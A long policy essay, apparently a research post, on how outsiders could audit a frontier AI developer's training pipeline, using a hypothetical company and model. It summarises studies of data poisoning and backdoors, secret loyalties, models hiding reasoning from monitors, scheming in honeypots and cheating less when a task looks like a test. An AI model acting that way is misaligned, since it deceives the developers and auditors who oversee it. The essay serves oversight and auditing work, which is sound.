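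Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be good progress, but for Calder's data centre a consistent 10% error comes to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. Lucid also acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale the system up to 100,000, and that the system can't check computers that lack its equipment. It cites a progress report in which Amodo rates several necessary parts as "not on track", including the security of the servers that would rerun the work and the assurance that the taps are correctly installed.

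IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to help fund this kind of work. Its August 2026 report responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI research. The report recommends shared hardware testbeds, prizes and building one fully verifiable data centre. A whole data centre would show whether the record accounts for all the computing at a realistic scale, which a trial on two servers can't do.

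### Finding the other buildings

An auditor with staff access at Calder has a much easier job than a rival government, although both need answers to the same questions.

| What the checker must establish | Auditor with staff access | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips Calder has | Purchase orders, rental contracts and visits to the buildings | Records of chip sales, and inspections at places it chooses |
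| How hard they worked | Job logs and electricity bills | Meters and taps that it can examine itself |
| What they did | Files, code and conversations with engineers | Reruns on isolated computers that both sides control |
| Whether there are other sites | Accounts, staff and data from electricity companies | Satellites, intelligence and its own inspections |

The auditor can compare records that different departments keep for different reasons. If Calder's finance team paid for 100,000 chips and its engineers list jobs on 90,000, Calder has to explain the other 10,000. Central records like the ones Anthropic plans would make the comparison quicker. The auditor still relies on Calder to provide the real ledgers, and on employees to report a project missing from them.

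A government can also use the power grid to search its own territory for unregistered clusters. Parshall starts from a draft treaty by MIRI that would let people own clusters smaller than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips without registering them. With cooling, 16 chips draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Electricity companies already find loads of this size. BC Hydro, in Canada, compared the power leaving its substations with customers' meter readings to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

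Very large runs would be hard to miss. Completing 10^27 operations in two years at a single site would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts, and satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 megawatts. A run of 10^26 operations could be split among about 130 sites with 16 chips each. Parshall counts roughly 235,000 American sites that could host 16 chips, and calculates that about 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. A run of 10^25 operations would require about 24,000 inspections a year, because there would be only 13 sites to find, or 40,000 in a less favourable scenario. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

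These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit one, that nobody generates their own power off the grid, and that the electricity meters are trustworthy. A rival state can't trust the meters when the other government controls the electricity company, so it would have to rely on satellites for the largest sites and negotiate thousands of surprise visits for the rest. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing abroad without the other side's cooperation.

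Deterring a rival also requires a higher chance of detection if the prize is large. In the formula Parshall uses, a rational state cheats whenever its chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). If a secret model is worth nine times the penalty, the checker needs at least a 90% chance of catching the run.

Harack suggests checking declared sites through a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A state would run its work on its own hardware, which would produce commitments that the other side can trust. The state would later bring the data to the neutral site for checking. This could establish what the declared chips did without exposing secrets, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared building. Cankaya agreed with a reader that the low-trust design has the same gap and needs at least a chip-tracking system that both sides trust. The draft treats the problem as out of scope,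 and Cankaya expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

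## Does a verified pipeline show that a model is safe?

Suppose every method described so far worked perfectly, and a checker had confirmed Calder's claims about data, training, tests, serving and completeness. Calder would still have to establish its sixth claim, that Heron behaves acceptably. Verification would confirm that the record shows what Calder did, but to argue for the sixth claim from the record alone, Calder would also need someone to work out from it what Heron learned.

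With ordinary software, the second step is often manageable, because programmers write explicit instructions that a reviewer can read. A model instead picks up its behaviour from patterns in its training data, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. A reviewer who has all 6 trillion of Heron's training tokens still can't reliably predict how Heron will behave.

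### Tracing a fault to its source

The record still helps an investigator who already knows what to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI later noticed that two-thirds of the mentions of goblins came from the 2.5% of answers written in an optional "Nerdy" style. It then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. The habit also spread to answers in other styles, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the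 model's answers as training examples.

The investigators could find the cause because OpenAI had kept the answers and their scores. If an intruder had altered those files, they might have blamed the wrong reward. But as far as anyone knows, nothing in the files was false, and OpenAI still didn't notice the problem until goblins appeared in the answers. By the time it found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same problem.

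A goblin is easy to spot, but if Heron had instead learned to give slightly worse advice to one company's competitors, Calder might never have started investigating.

### Secrecy and integrity

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish keeping a model secret, so that nobody steals the weights or training data, from preserving its integrity, so that nobody secretly changes the model, its data or the systems that train and run it. Calder could guard Heron's weights perfectly and still serve a model that somebody poisoned during training. They think integrity has received too little attention, whereas companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their services running, and RAND has already published a framework for protecting weights from theft.

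Some attackers might only want to make a model worse, which ordinary performance tests should reveal. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about attacks that make the model work for someone else. An attacker could plant a backdoor, or could train the model to have a secret loyalty, meaning that it advances the interests of a person, company or state without disclosing this. In the most sophisticated form of secret loyalty, the model looks for opportunities by itself and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought models weren't yet capable of this but might be soon. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, a habit that would matter to users even if nobody had planted it.

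Many of the report's recommendations for infrastructure resemble the methods in earlier sections. It recommends that companies regularly compare the hash of the model they serve with the hash of the approved one, require several people to approve a release or a dataset change, and keep data in storage that nobody can overwrite. It also recommends that they keep their data filters secret so that attackers can't practise against them.

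These measures would stop many intruders and some disloyal employees, but Banerjee and Aarne also warn about executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. If Calder's chief executive ordered staff to train a loyalty into Heron, the records could show that both the data and the release were properly approved.

For models, they recommend tests at every checkpoint that analyse the weights as well as question the model. They also want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence teams try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison models. The firms would work on replica systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it. Such exercises would measure how often an audit misses a known problem, which signed paperwork cannot show.

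### Poison that a careful reader misses

Even an audit of the training data may not establish how a model will behave, because a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents, averaging about 1,150 tokens each, backdoored models with up to 13 billion weights. Suppose the same number would work on Heron, and Calder's filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker would then have to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to get through, or about 288 million tokens in total, which is 0.005% of Heron's training data.

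This assumes that the filter never flags harmless text. If it flagged 1% of the harmless text, that would be 60 billion tokens, about 200 for every poisoned one. Calder would have to throw away a lot of good data or find people to check it.

Some poisoned documents don't look suspicious. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. With "inductive backdoors", neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the data, because the model arrives at both by generalising. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of attack. An auditor could therefore read every line of Calder's files and still not know what Heron had learned.

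Provenance records can sometimes reveal risks that an auditor couldn't find by reading the training data. In "subliminal learning", a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if both models derive from the same base model. An auditor with a record of which model wrote each synthetic document could therefore tell where the risk lies.

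### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much auditors can discover with different kinds of access. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to identify the objective. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report in an article for the Foundation for American Innovation that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only question the model, as most outside auditors do, failed.

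This is good evidence that auditors need to do more than chat with the model. It doesn't show how much the training data helped by itself, because the team that failed had neither the data nor the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools for analysing a model's internal activity could also recover hidden objectives in this kind of exercise. The teams also knew there was a hidden objective to find, whereas Heron's auditor wouldn't know whether there was one and would have to decide when to stop looking.

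In their own experiment, Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen, a family of open models, to favour a particular politician in certain situations, including by encouraging harmful acts, and to behave normally otherwise. The models favoured the politician in about 70% of the situations meant to trigger this behaviour. The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models. None revealed the loyalty when the questions drew on no prior knowledge of it, or only on knowledge of what would trigger it. When the questions drew on the politician's identity instead, the best method succeeded 17% of the time.

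An AI system that read samples of the training data did much better. It found planted examples even when they were only about one conversation in 32, although more of its alarms were false as the examples became rarer. So access to the data can reveal a loyalty that questioning the model misses. But the planted conversations openly showed an assistant encouraging harm, which an AI reader should notice. They were also far more common than 250 poisoned documents in a collection of a billion, which would be one in 4 million.

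### A review that found nothing

Anthropic's review of later training data, which it stopped running routinely, was an audit of this kind. It was meant to check whether a representative sample of the data and rewards egregiously conflicted with Claude's constitution "in ways that Claude itself can detect". The review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that a recent repeat on a sample of training data had again flagged nothing.

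The obvious reading is that the data was clean, or at least that the other checks had already dealt with the serious problems, in which case Anthropic was right to spend its time elsewhere. The other reading is that the data contained problems the review couldn't detect. The review covered a sample, looked only for egregious conflicts, and was limited to what Claude could recognise. A reviewer who reads one document in 1,000 has a 22% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned documents. A review like this might also have passed the goblin reward, since a request for a playful, nerdy style doesn't conflict with a sensible constitution.

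*nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous critic, raised the same difficulty about Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4. The critic doubted that the model was secretly dangerous, but asked whether a deceptive model would have led to the same reassuring report.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the review catches real problems. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Calder's later training data contains a serious problem. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the review catches nine in ten such problems, but only to about 9% if it catches one in ten.

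Calder could measure the catch rate by hiding known bad examples in the data before the review. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for data filters and call it canary testing. Anthropic's update mentions no such test of its data review. It does say that the company tested its wider arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. Without a measured catch rate, outsiders can't tell which of the two readings is right, and I suspect Anthropic can't be sure either.

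### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, divides the claim that a model is safe into parts that need different evidence. Its October 2026 paper, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, is about subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developer aligns and controls it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue.

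| Claim | What training records contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Most of the evidence: tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Judgment about what the rewards taught |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | Proof that the testers had the right model | The tests themselves |
| The model never attempted subversion while in use inside the company | Very little | Complete logs of internal use, and monitors that work |
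| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Evidence of whether training taught the model to disguise its reasoning | Tests of the monitors |

A verified pipeline would help most with the claim about rewards, but the surviving files may not be enough. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that an evaluator could read all the data behind a model and still get a false sense of security. Suppose Calder sees troubling reasoning in one of Heron's checkpoints, goes back to an earlier one and adds examples of reasoning that looks better. Each such decision can be sensible, but if Calder does this often enough, it may select a model that hides its reasoning. The records for the final Heron would cover only the branch that looked good. Apollo therefore wants developers to document what they saw at each decision and what they did about it.

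Apollo also wants evaluators to test checkpoints from the middle of training, because a bad tendency may be visible for a while and then disappear from view. Open models already allow this. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning to look for an effect that Apollo and OpenAI reported, in which models come to care about pleasing whatever grades them. The effect did not appear in Olmo. An outsider couldn't have run the experiment on a closed model without the company's help.

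The claim about tendencies rests on tests, and some of the results are encouraging. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software, with opportunities to misbehave. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently.

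Such results mean less if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a few days and covered a single task, very tentative. Still, a signed report that Heron refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests would be just as valid if Heron had refused because it recognised the test.

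### AI systems as readers of the record

These records are too long for people to read in full. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to finish Heron's pretraining data. An AI system will have to do most of the reading, so the safety claim will also depend on that system.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, discuss a similar problem with the AI monitors that watch agents inside companies, which developers often build from their own models. They want evaluators to check that the monitors cover every use, that they would detect serious misbehaviour, and that there is good reason to trust them. An AI reader of training records needs the same checks. If Calder uses an earlier Heron to read the new Heron's data, the reader may share the blind spots or loyalties that the audit is meant to find.

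Calder could use a model from another developer as a second reader. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that governments could buy AI systems from several companies and use them to check each other's work. Two models trained on much the same web pages may still miss the same things, so both would need hidden test examples.

Calder would be reluctant to send its data to a rival's model or an outside evaluator. Apollo suggests that the evaluator could instead send grading instructions for the developer to run, and the developer could return only the scores. Without further checks, the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the instructions honestly. Calder could remove much of the need for that trust by running the reader in a protected environment and attesting that the agreed model applied the agreed instructions to every file under the published root. Apollo expects that evaluators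 would still need to see some raw data to write good instructions.

The commitments would also let auditors repeat the search later. If Calder keeps the files, an auditor with a better reader can search exactly the same data in 2028 and may find what today's systems miss, though customers would have been using Heron for two years by then.

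## Who would do the auditing?

Any checking method needs someone to decide which of Calder's files to open, interpret the results and report them to others. Calder could use its internal auditors or invite outside evaluators. A government could require Calder to hire a licensed private auditor, or it could send its own staff. Under an international agreement, inspectors from other countries might do some of the work.

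| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially everything | Know Calder's systems best | Weak, since Calder employs them | Can warn the board |
| Invited evaluators | Whatever Calder agrees to | High, but in a few small organisations | Depends on funding; Calder can end the arrangement | Can publish, within agreed limits |
| Licensed private auditors | Whatever the law requires | Few firms have the experience yet | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can withhold approval |
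| Government staff | Whatever the law requires, plus classified information | Uneven, as companies pay more | Independent of Calder, but not of politicians | Can fine or block, if the law allows |
| International inspectors | Whatever a treaty allows | No such body exists yet | Independent of any single state, at best | Can report a violation to the other states |

Internal auditors know where the records are, but a chief executive who had ordered staff to give Heron a secret loyalty could also reassign an auditor who asked about it. The usual safeguard is for internal auditors to report directly to the board. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also requires large developers in the state to let staff report problems anonymously, update those who report every month, and send summaries to directors and officers every quarter. An engineer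 who knew about the second Heron could use this process even if no auditor had asked about it.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company is using it. Such tests also don't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

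Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill these gaps. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that the six staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, though, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

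Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large study from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and looked at Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, headcount, benchmark scores and use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

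So METR could inspect more than models. A checker would want data on training compute to test the training and completeness claims, but METR used it to estimate a rate of progress, not to confirm that certain data and code produced certain weights.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed. METR began this work two months before the October announcement, so later studies may have different terms.

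METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not support this conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

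An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either review. But in both cases METR agreed with the reassuring conclusion and disputed something less consequential for Anthropic. METR has not yet reached a conclusion that would test the arrangement harder, such as that Anthropic should stop a training run.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each assessment. He also quotes the scopes for Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms.

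| Assessor | Question | What it may examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did existing checks miss it? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only one run |
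| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from training | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains? | The model's internal activity | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These outsiders can therefore examine some training data and logs as well as models. But none of the four assessments is meant to establish which data and code produced a model's weights. If Calder offered the same terms, Apollo might discover that Heron's training had rewarded deception, but nobody would compare the data manifest with the files the training program read, or look for a second Heron.

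OpenAI also decides what to show. An assessor who receives "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" data can't easily tell what the company has left out. As a partial remedy, Transluce has negotiated that it can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Under the same terms, the public would at least learn if Calder refused to open a folder.

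The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see them, but the public won't.

Critics mostly complain that OpenAI promised more than this. In September, Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with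 an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

Access to Slack could matter a great deal for checking the completeness claim. If Calder's staff were training a second Heron, they would probably leave it out of the official records but still discuss its bugs on Slack.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. That is a fair answer for a pilot. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI begins in early December and lasts six weeks, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

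### What the law requires

All these evaluators depend on invitations. With SB 315, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. A company that becomes large enough later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

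The law sets rules for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

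Law firms describe the scope of the audit slightly differently. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine the risks of models and the measures against them. Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for a developer's safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what that framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models.

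If the second description is more accurate, an Illinois audit would check Calder's pipeline only against the promises in Calder's framework. If Calder wrote that it keeps signed records of every training run, the auditor could ask to see them. If Calder wrote only that it takes "appropriate measures" to protect training, the audit would be much easier to pass, which would give developers a reason to promise less.

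Anthropic thinks AI could be doing the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, about a year before the first compulsory audit.

Some state legislators would rather license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to do the auditing. California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. This protection would give Calder a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also to choose the least demanding certifier. Congress has not acted on OpenAI's related proposal that CAISI certify private assessors.

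The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Calder couldn't choose or dismiss them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is already in place, but it requires much less. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. A pledge in those words would cover METR's six staff at Anthropic, but also a consultant who visited Calder for a week and saw only what Calder wanted to show.

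### Who pays and who chooses

Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for the work described here, and METR is funded by donations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator can still depend on a company for things other than money. OpenAI supplies Transluce with computing, devices and a workspace, and METR uses access and tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering. An evaluator can't do its job without access, so Calder could put pressure on an unpaid evaluator by threatening to withdraw it.

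Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

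His objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The charge of bias is weaker, given METR's critical reviews, though even sincere evaluators can find it hard to think badly of their friends.

Other evaluators have different ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting. Apollo has tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming, so it may now be assessing methods it helped improve. Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.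 Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business but presumably wants to keep it.

By 5 December, Anthropic had not yet published its promised proposal on funding evaluators and protecting their independence, which is due on 15 December.

There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully than those under the old system, who kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when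 the true figure was usually higher. The factories under the new system also polluted less.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would work well for claims about Heron's record, because a second auditor can hash the same files or rerun the same training segment and should get nearly the same result. It would work less well for a judgment that Heron has no secret loyalty, because two careful auditors could disagree and nobody would know which was right.

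### Who may redact, and who is liable

Companies have a reasonable case for some redactions, because full details of Heron's training could help competitors and full details of its weaknesses could help attackers. But an embarrassing finding often contains confidential details, so Calder could remove the evidence for it and truthfully cite confidentiality.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rights make heavy redaction embarrassing for OpenAI, although readers still can't see the removed evidence.

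A better arrangement would give a second reader the full report. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore judge whether the cuts would mislead the public. A regulator could compare both versions of an auditor's report on Calder in the same way.

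An auditor who gives a wrong opinion currently risks little except its reputation. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that the law expressly rules out private lawsuits. A customer who relied on a careless audit of Heron would have to sue on other grounds, perhaps breach of contract or negligence.

Making auditors pay for every mistake would also be a bad idea. A non-profit with a few dozen staff couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and probably couldn't insure against one, so it would refuse the work or fill its reports with disclaimers. It seems fairer to make auditors liable only for careless work. An auditor that agreed to check 300 randomly chosen documents should be liable if it signed the report after checking 30, but not if it checked all 300 and missed 250 poisoned documents among a billion.

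The SAFE AI Act draft would instead make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Calder would then have a financial reason to want an auditor who finds problems early, and its insurers might require one.

### Private firms or public officials

Competing private auditors could expand more quickly than a government agency and pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. They could also try different methods, which is useful while nobody knows which work best. If Calder didn't trust one firm with its secrets, it could hire another. But it might also switch firms because the first was too strict. Customers who see only a certificate can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, so lenient auditors would tend to win business.

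Public auditors don't need Calder to hire them again. A law could let them demand purchase records and enter buildings without notice, which would help them search for undeclared processors. They could also use intelligence that no private firm would be allowed to see. But a government may be one of Calder's customers, or may want its own country's companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. A new administration could tell its evaluators to go easier on the industry. Public auditors may also lack the staff to finish their tests on time.

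The most promising design probably combines private and public auditing. Private firms would do most of the work, and a public body would license them, assign them to companies, repeat a random selection of their checks and keep the right to enter any site. This would cost more than either system alone, and no government has tried it on an AI company. It would also do little to reassure a rival state, which would see a government vouching for its own industry.

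### How many auditors there are

Nobody appears to have counted the people who could do this work, but the announced teams are small. METR has six people with access at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so two competing companies rely partly on the same small organisation. If METR's methods can't detect some kind of problem, both companies' assessments could miss it.

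METR's study at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the workload. The study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. If each of the six claims about Heron took as much work, a full audit would need about 165 person-weeks, or roughly three and a half years of one person's time. At that rate, auditing ten developers every year would take a staff of about 35 full-time people, which is small for an accounting firm but large compared with the teams now inside these companies.

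Not all of those people need rare skills. An ordinary financial auditor could compare Calder's invoices for processors with its list of training runs, and a competent security engineer could check signatures and attestations. People who can judge what a model learned from its rewards, or whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test, are harder to find, and they can usually earn more by building models.

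Training more auditors wouldn't be enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argues that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She writes that companies don't usually make standardised, falsifiable claims about safety, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. An auditor with enough access could test Calder's statement that it trained Heron on 1,000 processors for 50 days, but if Calder stated that Heron posed a low risk, two expert auditors with the same access might not agree on what to measure.

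## Against what standard would a pipeline be judged?

A standard specifies in advance what an auditor has to measure and what counts as a pass. Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind. Most published AI standards cover a company's procedures, and a company can comply with them while giving a false account of how it trained a model.

### What a standard has to settle

Calder claims, for example, that the labels on Heron's training data are correct. A standard would have to make this claim precise enough to test, such as "fewer than 1% of the documents under the published root have a wrong label." It would also have to specify which evidence counts. It should accept documents that the auditor chose after Calder published the root, but not a memo from Calder's data team.

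The standard has to set the sample size and the number of errors allowed together. Without such a rule, a strict auditor and a lenient one could both defend their choice. If the auditor checks 300 documents and fails Calder for a single wrong label, a pass gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. But if Calder is honest and its staff mislabel one document in 1,000 by accident, it would still fail 26% of the time. If the auditor checks 473 documents and allows one error, a pass gives the same confidence, and the honest company fails only 8% of the time.

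Financial auditors often ignore errors below a certain size, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of a company's profit before tax. A percentage makes little sense for poisoned data, because 250 documents in a billion could be enough to plant a backdoor. A pipeline standard would need to base its tolerance on the possible harm or state explicitly that the check doesn't cover backdoors.

The standard also determines what the auditor may conclude. Financial auditors can give four opinions, all of which would suit claims about Heron. An unqualified opinion means the claim is right in every respect that matters. A qualified opinion means it's right apart from something the auditor names, such as two weeks of later training without records. An adverse opinion means the claim is wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide, which is probably the only honest opinion on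 Calder's completeness claim today.

Auditors also say how much work is behind an opinion. "Reasonable assurance" means they have done enough to state that the claim is correct, while "limited assurance" means they have done less and state only that they found no sign of a problem. In an agreed-upon procedures report, they give no opinion and report only what they did and found, for instance that they opened 473 documents and found one wrong label. This may be the best kind of report for AI pipelines at first, because the field hasn't agreed on what a good result is.

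### Rules on paper, rules in use and true results

Suppose Calder has a rule that two engineers must approve every change to Heron's training data. An auditor can check that the rule exists by reading it. The auditor can check whether staff followed it by picking 25 changes from the past year and looking for two approvals on each. The auditor has to inspect the data itself to check that the engineers approved a true description of each change.

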